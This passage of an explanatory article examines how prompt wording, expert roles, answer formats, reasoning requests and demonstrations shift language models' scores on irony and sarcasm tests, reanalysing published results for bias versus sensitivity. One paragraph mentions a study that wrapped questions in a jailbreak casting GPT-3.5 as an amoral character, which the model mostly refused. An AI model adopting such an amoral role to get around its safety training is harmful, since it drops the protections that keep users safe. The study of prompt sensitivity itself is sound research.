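| Asking for reasoning | "Work on this step by step" | Yes, though the model can now build on its own notes |

A new prompt can also change the score in two ways. It may help the model tell ironic remarks from sincere ones, which raises its sensitivity (d′), or it may only make the model more or less likely to answer "ironic" whether or not the remark is ironic, which changes its response bias (c). A prompt that only changes c can raise the score on one test and lower it on another with a different mix of ironic and sincere remarks. In the experiment by Sato and colleagues, every remark in the irony items was ironic,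 so a greater tendency to interpret remarks as ironic could by itself explain why a summary of Grice's theory helped GPT-4o.

### Naming irony

When Amy lies to the director, a model can answer correctly about her beliefs and aims but still mistake her lie for irony. A tester who asked only whether she believes what she said would miss this mistake, because the answer is "no" for both lies and irony.

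A test can also give away the ironic reading without using the word "irony". In an item from *(RSA)²* (2025), Lara tries on a dress and asks Simon whether it fits. He says that it is clearly the perfect size and length for her. The dress fits perfectly in one version of the story and is far too long in the other. One of the four answer choices is that Lara needs a shorter dress. A model can pick that answer because the story says the dress is too long, without considering what Simon meant. An open question would require the model to come up with the ironic reading itself.

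Other prompts go much further and give the model most of a theory of irony. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) includes a prompt for judging sarcasm in clips. The model has to infer whether the speaker wants the audience to understand a meaning that contrasts with the literal one. It must then check for a deliberate mismatch between the words and the situation, and answer "true" only if a reasonable audience would recognise the opposite attitude.

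A model that followed these instructions shouldn't call Amy's lie ironic, since she doesn't want the director to notice anything. If models make that mistake because they have a loose idea of what "ironic" means, it makes sense to give them a definition. But the score then shows how well the model applies the definition, and is weaker evidence of whether it would notice irony without help. Any flaw in the definition also affects the model's answers. This one relies on an opposite interpretation, so it could rule out Sperber and Wilson's example of the mother and the messy room, which is ironic but has no meaning to reverse.

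Spelling out a step in the prompt can also help locate the source of a mistake. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe stories in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Even when the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 could fail to recognise that the person would see the popcorn and not believe the label. Later research found that spelling out what transparency implies resolved many of these errors, though it also made the test easier. Some of the errors therefore seem to come from a missing fact about transparent bags rather than an inability to keep track of beliefs.

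### Giving the model a role

A popular prompting tip is to tell the model that it is an expert. Amin and Schuller (2024), in *On Prompt Sensitivity of ChatGPT in Affective Computing*, tested this on a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They used 1,000 headlines from the collection in which headlines from The Onion are labeled sarcastic and those from HuffPost serious. Their base prompt was an instruction to guess the label and reply with nothing else. The other prompts in the table added a role, and one also added a list of formatting rules.

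| Role | Accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 60.5% |
| World-class expert at sarcasm detection | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| The same expert, with detailed formatting rules | 63.2% | 60.5% |
| World-class expert at Python programming | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Confused person who is "just barely guessing" | 58.3% | 52.1% |

Average recall is the mean of the share of sarcastic headlines that the model labels sarcastic and the share of serious headlines that it labels serious. A model that gives every headline the same label scores 50%, however many of the headlines are sarcastic.

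Accuracy and average recall together give a rough idea of whether a role changed ability or bias. The figures are only possible if at least 56% of the headlines have the same label. If 57% came from HuffPost, GPT-3.5 with no role had a hit rate of about 48% and a false-alarm rate of about 27%, so its d′ was about 0.6. As a sarcasm expert, it had about 81% hits and 35% false alarms, for a d′ of about 1.3. The role made the model readier to answer "sarcastic", but it also helped it separate the two kinds of headline. (Some of that may have been better recognition of The Onion's style.)

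Bias mostly explains GPT-3.5's low score when told to act as the confused person. On the same assumption, it called only about one headline in twenty sarcastic in this role. The prompt describes somebody who doesn't know much about sarcasm, so a model that plays the part well should do badly, and the low score isn't really a failure. Amin and Schuller also suspect that the model was playing the part. In this role, its accuracy at detecting toxic comments, which it normally did well, fell from 87.9% to 67.2%.

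The ten-point gain for the sarcasm expert almost disappeared when the prompt kept the sentence about the world-class expert but added formatting rules, such as not explaining the answer and not writing "I think". This casts doubt on the gain. The expert role also did not help when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, where accuracy went from 64.9% to 63.3%. It made hardly any difference to detecting toxic comments or telling positive tweets from negative ones.

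Amin and Schuller left out replies that their program couldn't read as labels, including 42 from the plain expert prompt. Counting all 42 as wrong would still leave an accuracy of 69%, so the excluded replies don't explain the gain. The gain seems real for this model, these headlines and this exact prompt, but it is poor evidence that telling a model it is an expert makes it better at recognizing sarcasm. The researchers reasonably describe models as "hypersensitive" to specific parts of a prompt.

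More recent studies of roles tested other tasks, but they give little reason to expect a general benefit. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) covers six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, a short expert role lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and longer roles lowered it further. Expert roles did improve scores for writing and for extracting information, but labelling a remark as sarcastic seems closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to writing an essay, so the MMLU result is probably more relevant. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), which covers 38 expert roles, reports small overall differences. The roles made open-ended answers sound more expert and better structured, but also harder to read and less direct.

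Some roles change whose judgment the model has to give. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes an experiment in which the words "If you were a …" came before a gambling task. As the character's age rose from 2 to 20, the models tried fewer new options, much as children do as they grow up. Zheng and colleagues added ages to their emoji prompts for a similar purpose. If a tester asks how a teenager would read a post, a different answer isn't necessarily less accurate.

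### Fixing the answer format

Researchers who label thousands of tweets often ask for answers in a standard data format so that a program can read them. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested how much the choice of format matters. One of their 11 tasks was detecting sarcasm in 1,000 tweets from *iSarcasm*, the dataset in which writers labelled their own tweets. They tested a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (2023). The table gives the accuracy on sarcasm of GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama model.

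| Requested format | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 61% |
| Python list | 63% | 71% |
| JSON | 57% | 77% |
| CSV | 65% | 73% |
| YAML | 56% | 69% |
| XML | 59% | 36% |

These formats differ only in how they lay out the data, which has nothing to do with sarcasm, yet Llama's accuracy ranged from 36% to 77% across them. JSON was Llama's best format and one of GPT-3.5's worst, so no single format would suit both models. If one team had tested Llama with JSON and another with XML, they would have reached very different conclusions about how well it understands sarcasm.

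Even smaller changes to the prompt affected the answers. When Salinas and Morstatter added "Thank you." after the instruction that asked for a Python list, 506 of Llama 2 70B's 1,000 answers changed, but its accuracy fell only from 71% to 62%. If all the answers were readable, about 300 went from right to wrong and about 210 from wrong to right. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so accuracy can hide most of the instability. The same two words changed only 41 of GPT-3.5's answers.

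Larger models were generally more stable across all 11 tasks, but the effect of "Thank you." on Llama is a clear exception. The direction of an effect is also hard to predict. Turning the question into a command raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy on sarcasm from 23% to 51% but lowered the mid-sized one's from 48% to 35%. Adding "I won't tip by the way" lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 60% when the answer had to be a Python list, but raised it from 65% to 70% when the prompt specified no format.

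These results can't show whether the changes affected ability or bias, because Salinas and Morstatter don't give separate figures for sarcastic and sincere tweets. Most tweets in the full *iSarcasm* dataset are sincere. If the same is true of the sample, a format could raise accuracy just by making a model answer "not sarcastic" more often.

Some of the low scores may also come from answers that Salinas and Morstatter's program couldn't read. In an extreme case, they put the question inside a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, which told GPT-3.5 to play an amoral character. The model gave no valid answer to about 90% of the questions across all tasks, mostly because it refused, and its accuracy on sarcasm was 0%. This doesn't mean the model had lost the ability to recognise sarcasm, because Salinas and Morstatter count a refusal as a wrong answer. Amin and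 Schuller leave unreadable answers out, so the same behaviour can produce very different scores.

Asking for yes or no instead of a free answer is a bigger change than asking for JSON, because it limits what the model can say. Tamás and colleagues found that both people and models did worse on such closed questions. A yes or no can also be hard to interpret. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether a speaker believed an ironic remark, and sometimes got answers beginning "Yes, they did not believe that". They scored these answers by the explanation, whereas a program that checked only the first word would have marked them wrong.

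### Asking for reasoning

If irony takes several steps to work out, a model might do better when it writes those steps down. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,000 tweets from SemEval-2018, which three annotators had labelled as ironic or not. They asked GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two low-cost models from 2024, whether each tweet contained "ironic or sarcastic elements".

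With this question alone, Gemini labeled almost every tweet ironic. It correctly labeled only 6% of the non-ironic tweets (a recall of 0.06). Chain-of-thought prompting raised this recall to 0.38 (0.37 in the appendix). Schmitt and colleagues report that the technique improved Gemini's irony detection by up to 46%, which is the relative gain in its weighted F-score, from 0.41 to 0.60. This score averages the F-scores for the two classes, giving more weight to the larger class. Accuracy rose by nine percentage points, from 54% to 63%.

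Readers can calculate d′ and c from the recall figures in the appendix. The chain-of-thought prompt included a worked example, so the table also shows the results of asking for reasoning without an example and of giving an example without reasoning.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: question only | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.8 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: reasoning only | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.7 | −1.6 |
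| Gemini 1.5 Flash: example only | 0.94 | 0.72 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: reasoning and example | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini: question only | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini: reasoning only | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini: example only | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini: reasoning and example | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1.1 | −0.6 |

Gemini's gain looks like a change in bias, since its c moved from −1.9 to −0.8 while its d′ stayed at about 0.8. A small improvement in d′ is also possible. The published rates have only two decimal places, and d′ is very sensitive to rounding when the hit rate is near 1, so the original d′ could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.1. But a change in bias is enough to explain the gain. With a d′ of 0.8 and no bias, Gemini would have got about 65% right, slightly more than it did with chain-of-thought prompting.

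The change is still useful to somebody who wants to filter ironic tweets out of customer feedback, since they would much prefer a model that doesn't flag nearly everything. But the table gives little support for Schmitt and colleagues' suggestion that Gemini benefited from structured reasoning. Asking for reasoning without an example barely reduced the false alarms. One example without reasoning lowered the rate from 0.94 to 0.72, which is most of the way to 0.63.

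GPT-4o-mini was much less biased to begin with, and no prompt improved it much. Four examples without reasoning worked best, raising its weighted F-score from 0.73 to 0.76, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Asking for reasoning made it significantly worse. It became more inclined to answer "ironic" and less able to tell ironic tweets from non-ironic ones.

One of GPT-4o-mini's errors suggests how reasoning first can lead it to label a sincere tweet ironic. A basketball fan had written that it was "kind of amazing" that Denver got two players in exchange for one. The model correctly called the tweet non-ironic when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it wrote that the tweet *could* be ironic if the writer thought Denver had got a much better deal than expected, and then answered "yes". Almost any enthusiastic remark can be read as ironic with enough effort, and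 a model that searches for such a reading may treat finding one as evidence of irony. The question may have made this worse by asking about an ironic "element", which a tweet can have without being ironic overall.

Schmitt and colleagues also tried self-consistency, running the chain-of-thought prompt three times per tweet and taking the most common answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 67% to 59%, and Gemini's from 63% to 55%. These drops are hard to explain because the settings allowed little randomness, so the three runs should mostly have agreed and the majority vote should have been about as accurate as a single run. Something else may have differed between the two experiments.

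### Failing to infer and declining to commit

The wording of a question can also affect whether a model gives a definite answer. In 2023, Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on several kinds of story that psychologists use to study theory of mind. For irony, they used 12 short stories that ended in either an ironic or a sincere remark, and asked whether the speaker believed it. Each model took this test in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 did significantly better than the 50 people who took the same test. GPT-3.5 did worse than people because it missed some of the irony, though it made no mistakes on the sincere remarks. Llama made mistakes on both ironic and sincere remarks.

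Because the question was about belief, GPT-4's success doesn't show that it could have told irony from a lie. Keller and Eisenmann mention another criticism, that GPT-4 had probably seen the tests during training. This is less of a problem here because the irony stories, which came from an eye-tracking study, were not publicly available. The other tests were, but Strachan and colleagues wrote additional stories for them with the same logic, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals.

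GPT-4 scored below people on only one test, the one about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa arrives and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible". The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is "no". GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would feel hurt, but it typically replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Llama, otherwise the weakest of the three models, got nearly everything right on this test and outperformed people.

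The researchers considered three explanations for GPT-4's result: it might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, thought of the right explanation without being able to rank it above the others, or ranked the explanations correctly but been too cautious to settle on one. To test these, they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved a great deal but still missed about 9% of the faux pas.

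A model that always assumed the speaker didn't know would also have got full marks, because that was always the right answer. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion. At school he was an awkward boy who wrote poetry. In one ending she complains to him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry, which suggests that she doesn't recognise him. In another she asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she does. In the third she asks him where the bar is, which doesn't suggest either.

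GPT-4's answers changed in the right direction for both informative endings. Of its 90 answers about the neutral ending, 42 were undecided, compared with only 6 about the faux pas and 17 about the ending in which the speaker knows. None of Llama's answers were undecided, and they didn't differ significantly between the neutral ending and the one in which the speaker knows. Llama's excellent score on the original stories therefore seems to have come largely from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know, so the original question made the worse model look better.

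So GPT-4 could make the inference, but it didn't commit to it when the question seemed to call for certainty. Whether that counts as a mistake is debatable, because the story never states what Lisa knew, and "unclear" is a defensible reply to someone who wants only what the text establishes. Readers of the original question have to guess how much certainty the tester expects, and most assume that a likely explanation will do. Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was cautious because OpenAI had trained it not to make things up. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show what caused the caution.

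All these experiments on irony, sarcasm and faux pas used models from 2023 and 2024, so the effects of wording may be larger or smaller in the best models of December 2026. The faux pas design would be easy to reuse on those models. In one version of the opera story, Amy sings well, Cathy doesn't, and Amy says they were both superb. A model that replies "I can't tell whether she is mocking Cathy or consoling her" fails a yes/no test, even if it has identified both readings. A tester could instead ask which reading is more likely, add a hint of malice to one version and a hint of kindness to another, and count the "can't tell" answers separately.

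## How the examples placed in the prompt change the score

Besides rewording the instruction, a tester can add demonstrations (solved examples) to the prompt. A pair of tweets labelled "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic" can affect a model's answers in several ways other than by teaching it about sarcasm.

Demonstrations show the answer format, so a model given examples with one-word labels is more likely to reply with one word that a program can read. If four out of five demonstrations are sarcastic, the model may also become more likely to label any tweet sarcastic, which changes only its response bias (c). Demonstrations can show how a particular dataset defines "sarcastic", which might mean published in The Onion or labeled sarcastic by the author. They may also help the model infer what a writer meant from what they wrote. Any of these can raise the score, so a higher score alone doesn't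 show that the model got better at this inference.

Suppose a model has to judge the remark "So glad they moved the meeting to Friday afternoon." The writer could be annoyed about losing the start of the weekend or relieved to have more time to prepare. The tester puts one of these two invented sets of demonstrations before it:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | "Thrilled to spend my birthday at the dentist." | "Oh sure, because that worked so well last time." |
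| Not sarcastic | "The library closes at six today." | "So happy they moved the match to Sunday." |

Every label is reasonable, and each set has one sarcastic example and one sincere one. In set A, the cheerful remark is sarcastic and the sincere one is a flat statement of fact, so a model that copies the pattern will call the remark about the meeting sarcastic. In set B, the sarcastic remark has an obvious marker ("oh sure") and the sincere one is almost identical to the remark about the meeting, so a model that copies the pattern will probably answer "not sarcastic".

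### Implied answers to yes/no questions

Some of the best evidence about how examples in the prompt affect the score comes from a simpler task than irony. *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models understand implied answers to yes/no questions. Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work." He means no without saying so. As with irony, the reader has to work out what the speaker means, but unlike an ironic speaker, Juan also means what he literally says.

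The researchers wrote each exchange twice, once ending "which means no" and once "which means yes". They counted the model as correct if it gave a higher probability to the version with the right ending. The test had 600 exchanges, and the demonstrations came from another 118. Each exchange appeared in six templates. Three were written as narrative prose, and three put the question, the response and its meaning on separate lines. Twenty people each judged 150 exchanges without demonstrations and averaged 86.2%.

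OpenAI's text-davinci-001 had the best score without examples in the first version of the paper, 72.3%. Its successor, text-davinci-002, also from 2022, scored 70.6% with no examples, 75.6% with one, 79.6% with five and 80.6% with thirty. Ruis and colleagues concluded that larger models and longer prompts were unlikely to close the remaining gap with people.

They later added newer models and renamed the paper *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*. GPT-4 (2023) scored 81.8% with no demonstrations and 86.5%, the human level, with five that included written reasoning, so the original title was out of date within about a year. The new subtitle includes the phrase "fine-tuning strategy matters", which shifts the emphasis from what language models lack to how developers train them. The original conjecture was about size alone, and GPT-4 probably differs from the older models in its training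 as well, so its scores don't quite refute the conjecture.

Neither people nor GPT-4 could be expected to score 100%. For 30 of the exchanges, at most one of the five people who judged them agreed with the answer key, and the researchers think the key is wrong for 18 of these. In one, somebody asks "Are you busy?", the reply is "I'm drowning in work", and the answer in the key is "no".

GPT-4's results on the exchanges that most depend on context are more informative than its average. In one, someone offered a nightcap replies, "I've gotta get up early." Thirty solved examples barely raised GPT-4's score on these exchanges, from 71.6% with none to 72.0%. With five examples that included reasoning, it scored 81.6%, close to the human score of 83.2%.

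The reasoning in those demonstrations spells out the inference, repeatedly stating that Alice's reply must be relevant to Bob's question because she is cooperative. This is a simple version of Grice's theory. In one exchange, Bob asks whether a shop sells calculators and Alice says they are all sold out. GPT-4 answered "no" with five plain demonstrations, whichever template the researchers used. When it reasoned before answering, it concluded that the shop does sell calculators but has none in stock, which matches the answer key. The prompt also included an instruction to assume that Alice is cooperative, so the demonstrations may not account for all of the change.

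### Teaching a task or locating it

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the demonstrations in a prompt often only show GPT-3 which task to do, out of the many things it could do with the text. In their view, the model already learned the task in training. Translation is a good example, because ten pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from.

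One test compared two prompt formats for French-to-English translation, using two versions of GPT-3 (2020), Babbage and Curie. One format came from OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper, and the other was simpler, containing only "French:", the sentence and "English:". The scores use the BLEU scale, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches one by a person.

| | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
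| Original format, no demonstrations | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original format, ten demonstrations | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple format, no demonstrations | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple format, one demonstration | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple format, ten demonstrations | 24.1 | 33.4 |

The simple format with no demonstrations beat the original format with ten on Curie, but not on Babbage. A single demonstration lowered both models' scores, apparently because they treated the example as the start of a story and carried its content into the next translation. Ten demonstrations made the pattern clear enough to prevent this.

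This is weak evidence for a general theory because it covers only one task and two models. Reynolds and McDonell also couldn't fully reproduce OpenAI's scores. In their test, Curie scored 24.1 with one demonstration in the original format, while OpenAI had reported 31.4 for what Reynolds and McDonell assume is the same model. That difference is larger than the simple format's lead.

The two views predict different results, though. If demonstrations teach the task, wrong labels should lower the score substantially, additional examples should keep helping, and an instruction shouldn't be able to replace them. If demonstrations only locate the task, the labels should hardly matter, the gains from more examples should level off quickly, and a clear instruction should work about as well.

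Ruis and colleagues tested the first of these predictions by giving the demonstrations random labels. They used two base models, trained only to predict text, and two models also trained to follow instructions. The models date from 2020 to 2023.

| | No examples | One example | One, random label | Five examples | Five, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (base) | 57.2% | 65.7% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 64.7% |
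| Cohere 52B (base) | 58.5% | 63.0% | 58.3% | 65.1% | 60.5% |
| text-davinci-001 (instructions) | 72.3% | 72.7% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| Cohere-command 52B (instructions) | 60.2% | 72.8% | 72.0% | 75.4% | 73.5% |

Random labels lowered the base models' scores by four or five points in three of the four comparisons, but hardly affected the models trained to follow instructions. Cohere-command gained about 12 points from a single example even when its label was random, so it can't have learned from the example what the reply meant. Ruis and colleagues think it learned that the answer should be "yes" or "no". A random "yes" or "no" is still right about half the time, so reversing every label would be a stricter test.

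The other two predictions of the locating view also held up fairly well. The gains for text-davinci-002 mostly came from the first five demonstrations. The best template for text-davinci-001 includes an explicit question about whether the response implies yes or no. The model scored 76.5% with this template and no demonstrations, and adding some barely helped, perhaps because the instruction had already served the same purpose. But no instruction fully replaced the demonstrations for text-davinci-002. Without them, it never scored above 74.5% on any of the nine templates the researchers tried, six points below its score with thirty. A better instruction might exist, but the locating view is hard to test if its defenders can always appeal to a prompt that nobody has tried.

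Demonstrations can also teach a model something it has no other way to find out. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models sort bank customers' questions into categories with meaningless names such as "class_01". Llama 3.1 8B (2024) got up to about 80% right, which it could only have done by learning from the demonstrations what the names stood for.

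Sarcasm is probably in between. A model has already learned the word "sarcastic" in training, but the word doesn't show whether a dataset's labels come from hashtags, strangers or the people who wrote the texts. Random labels should therefore lower the score more on a sarcasm dataset with unusual labelling rules than they did on the implied answers.

### Two examples of sarcasm

*SarcasmBench*, the 2024 comparison in which prompted models did worse than trained classifiers, tested eleven language models from 2023 and 2024 on six datasets with three kinds of prompt. The first kind has only an instruction, the second adds examples, and the third adds examples and asks for reasoning. The main few-shot prompts had two examples, one sarcastic and one not, which a program picked from the training data for their similarity to the text the model had to judge.

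Few-shot prompts that asked for an answer without reasoning worked best on average. GPT-4 Turbo's average F-score fell from 68.4% to 64.7% when it had to reason first. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning doesn't suit the task because people recognise sarcasm intuitively and as a whole.

The results for individual models are much less consistent. On the first three datasets the researchers tabulate, plain answers beat reasoning for seven of the eleven models. Compared with no demonstrations, two demonstrations raised the average score for five models, lowered it for five and left one unchanged.

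One of these datasets is iSarcasmEval, in which writers labelled their own texts. The published percentages imply that 38 of its 299 test items are sarcastic, so readers can calculate how many sarcastic and non-sarcastic items a model classified as sarcastic.

| | Sarcastic items (of 38) | Sincere items (of 261) | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no demonstrations | 38 | 259 | 13% | 0.23 |
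| Llama 3 8B, two demonstrations | 3 | 11 | 85% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, two with reasoning | 17 | 112 | 56% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, two demonstrations | 34 | 58 | 79% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, two with reasoning | 33 | 97 | 66% | 0.39 |

Without demonstrations, Llama called 297 of the 299 texts sarcastic. With two, it called only 14 sarcastic. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 85%, but answering "not sarcastic" every time would give 87%, and its F-score halved. The demonstrations greatly changed Llama's bias but had little or no effect on its ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, which was very weak with all three prompts (d′ was never much above 0.3).

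The table also casts doubt on some of the apparent gains from reasoning over a plain answer. Llama's F-score was higher with reasoning, but Llama then labeled 45% of the sarcastic texts and 43% of the sincere ones as sarcastic, so it told them apart about as well as random guessing would.

GPT-4 Turbo could do the task, but reasoning made it worse at it. It found almost the same number of sarcastic texts as before but wrongly flagged 97 sincere ones instead of 58, so its d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.4. GPT-4o-mini made the same kind of error when Schmitt and colleagues asked it to reason about irony in tweets.

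On this dataset, the trained classifiers' lead over GPT-4 Turbo may not be real, because the F-scores may not be comparable. The researchers say they report macro F-scores, but GPT-4 Turbo's 0.52 covers only the sarcastic class. Its macro F-score would be about 0.70, higher than RoBERTa's published 0.64. RoBERTa's score does not appear to cover only the sarcastic class, because its precision and recall would then imply an accuracy of about 91% on this test set, and its published accuracy is 79%.

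### Is detecting sarcasm a step-by-step process?

Two of the researchers behind *SarcasmBench* also worked on a more direct test of the idea that sarcasm resists reasoning. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, designed four methods, which they call SarcasmCue. Two of them proceed in steps:

- **Chain of contradiction:** The model identifies the sentiment on the surface, works out the true intention, and answers "sarcastic" if they don't match.
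- **Graph of cues:** The model considers one cue at a time, such as punctuation or cultural background, and picks the next most useful one until it is confident enough to answer.

The other two don't depend on any order:

- **Bagging of cues:** The model judges the text several times, each time with a random selection of cues, and the majority answer wins.
- **Tensor of cues:** The model extracts linguistic, contextual and emotional cues separately, and a small trained network combines their numerical representations.

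If recognising sarcasm isn't a step-by-step process, the last two methods should do better. The researchers tested all four methods, without demonstrations, on the SemEval-2018 tweets, a set of sitcom lines, and debate posts from two collections. The table gives average macro F-scores for four models from 2024. The researchers didn't use the tensor method on GPT-4o or Claude because it requires access to a model's internal representations.

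| | Answer only | Ordinary reasoning | Chain of contradiction | Bagging of cues | Tensor of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 55.7% | 70.7% | 66.8% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 72.6% | 74.7% | 70.3% | |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 44.9% | 44.9% | 59.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 43.2% | 42.1% | 41.3% | 43.9% | 68.4% |

A step-by-step method did best on both stronger models. The tensor method did far better than the others on the two smaller ones, but it is the only method that learns from labelled examples, so its lead is weak evidence on whether detecting sarcasm is a sequential process. The bagging method needs no training, and it clearly helped Llama but not Qwen. Yao and colleagues admit that the comparison is inconclusive, though they think the results for the smaller models favour their hypothesis.

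The results are better evidence that the choice of steps matters. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4o's score by twelve points, while steps designed for sarcasm raised it by three. That gain comes mostly from the SemEval tweets, where the chain of contradiction added about seven points for both GPT-4o and Claude. On the other three datasets, it added less than three points for GPT-4o, and it lowered Claude's score on two of them.

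The chain of contradiction also builds in the shortcut from the opera experiment, because a model that follows the three steps could easily call Amy's lie to the director sarcastic. These datasets probably contain few such lies, so testing on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

A model's written steps don't necessarily resemble what happens in a person's head, so how well a prompt works on GPT-4o can't show whether people recognise sarcasm step by step.

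### Number, order and separators

In tests of sarcasm itself, the number of demonstrations has mattered less than one might expect. In *SarcasmBench*, GPT-4's F-score was 64.5% with no demonstrations, 67.5% with two, 63.4% with six and 64.3% with eight. Mistral 7B (2023), a much smaller model, rose from 51.6% with none to 55.8% with two, but only to 56.2% with eight. The chain of contradiction did slightly worse with one demonstration than with none, then improved with five and ten, much like the translation prompts. Schmitt and colleagues got their best result for GPT-4o-mini with four. These results suggest that a tester gains little by adding dozens of examples, though they don't point to an ideal number.

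The evidence on the order of examples comes from tasks other than sarcasm detection. Order could matter for sarcasm if, for instance, a model tends to repeat the last label it has seen. Ruis and colleagues repeated their test of implied answers on text-davinci-002 with three different random draws of five examples, and the average score only moved between 78.6% and 79.6%. However, each of the 600 questions had its own random examples, so lucky and unlucky orders would largely cancel out, hiding most of any effect. A tester who puts the same five examples in the same order before every question doesn't get this averaging. Lu and colleagues (2022), whose work Su and colleagues summarise, found that order alone can cause large swings in accuracy, and that the best order for one model often isn't the best for another. Later work found much less sensitivity to order in prompts with hundreds of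 examples.

Even the character between the examples can change the score. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators, including a new line, a comma and a hash sign, and changed nothing else in the prompt. The table shows the results for five models from 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| | Worst separator | Best separator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% (ampersand) | 52.0% (new line) |
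| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% (hash sign) | 65.0% (exclamation mark) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% (question mark) | 60.2% (exclamation mark) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (exclamation mark) |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (question mark) | 78.6% (at sign) |

The researchers could make any of the three small models rank first by choosing the separator. The larger Llama model was almost as sensitive to this choice as the smaller one on MMLU, and more sensitive on a test of common sense.

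GPT-4o has the widest range, nearly 46 points, but that figure is a little misleading because the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Its average across the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so it seems to have done reasonably well with most separators and scored far lower with the question mark. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the four open models' scores varied by only 2 to 10 points.

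Part of the problem seems to be that the model can't tell where one example ends and the next begins. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator, Llama 3.1 8B's average on the common-sense test rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. In a simpler task, looking up an entry in a list, the model's attention to the right entry was about 25% higher when the separator was a new line rather than a space.

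None of these are tests of irony, and the effect on MMLU and ARC varies too much in size to guess how large it would be on sarcastic tweets. Su and colleagues recommend a new line or an exclamation mark because both worked well across their models and tests. An exclamation mark is harmless after a multiple-choice question, but after "So glad they moved the meeting to Friday afternoon" it could look like part of the remark and change how sarcastic it sounds.

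## How to measure and report results across many prompts

Testing a model with only one instruction, one set of demonstrations and one separator gives one of the many scores the model could have received. Testers can't tell from that score alone whether it is near the top or the bottom of the range. They can address this by using several prompts, but they then have to decide which ones to try, how to score the answers and how to summarise the results.

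### The range across layouts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread, which estimates the range for changes in layout alone. It works in four steps:

1. The tester breaks the prompt's layout into parts. In "Passage: … Answer: …", these are the labels, the colon and space after each label, and whatever divides one field from the next.
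2. The tool generates other layouts by changing the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering of options. It never changes the words, so two layouts count as equivalent only if they have the same labels in the same structure.
3. It draws a random sample of these layouts and tests the model with them.
4. It subtracts the lowest accuracy from the highest. The difference is the *spread*.

The third step can require many answers from the model. Testing 320 layouts on 2,500 items each would take 800,000. FormatSpread therefore works in small batches and uses Thompson sampling to decide which layout to test next. For each layout, it keeps a probability distribution over the true accuracy, and this distribution narrows as results come in. To look for the best layout, it draws one random value from each distribution, tests the layout with the highest value on another batch, and updates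 that layout's distribution. This concentrates testing on layouts that have done well or might still turn out to be good. FormatSpread uses half of the answers to find the best layout and half to find the worst. With 40,000 answers, 5% of the full number, its estimate came within two points of the true spread.

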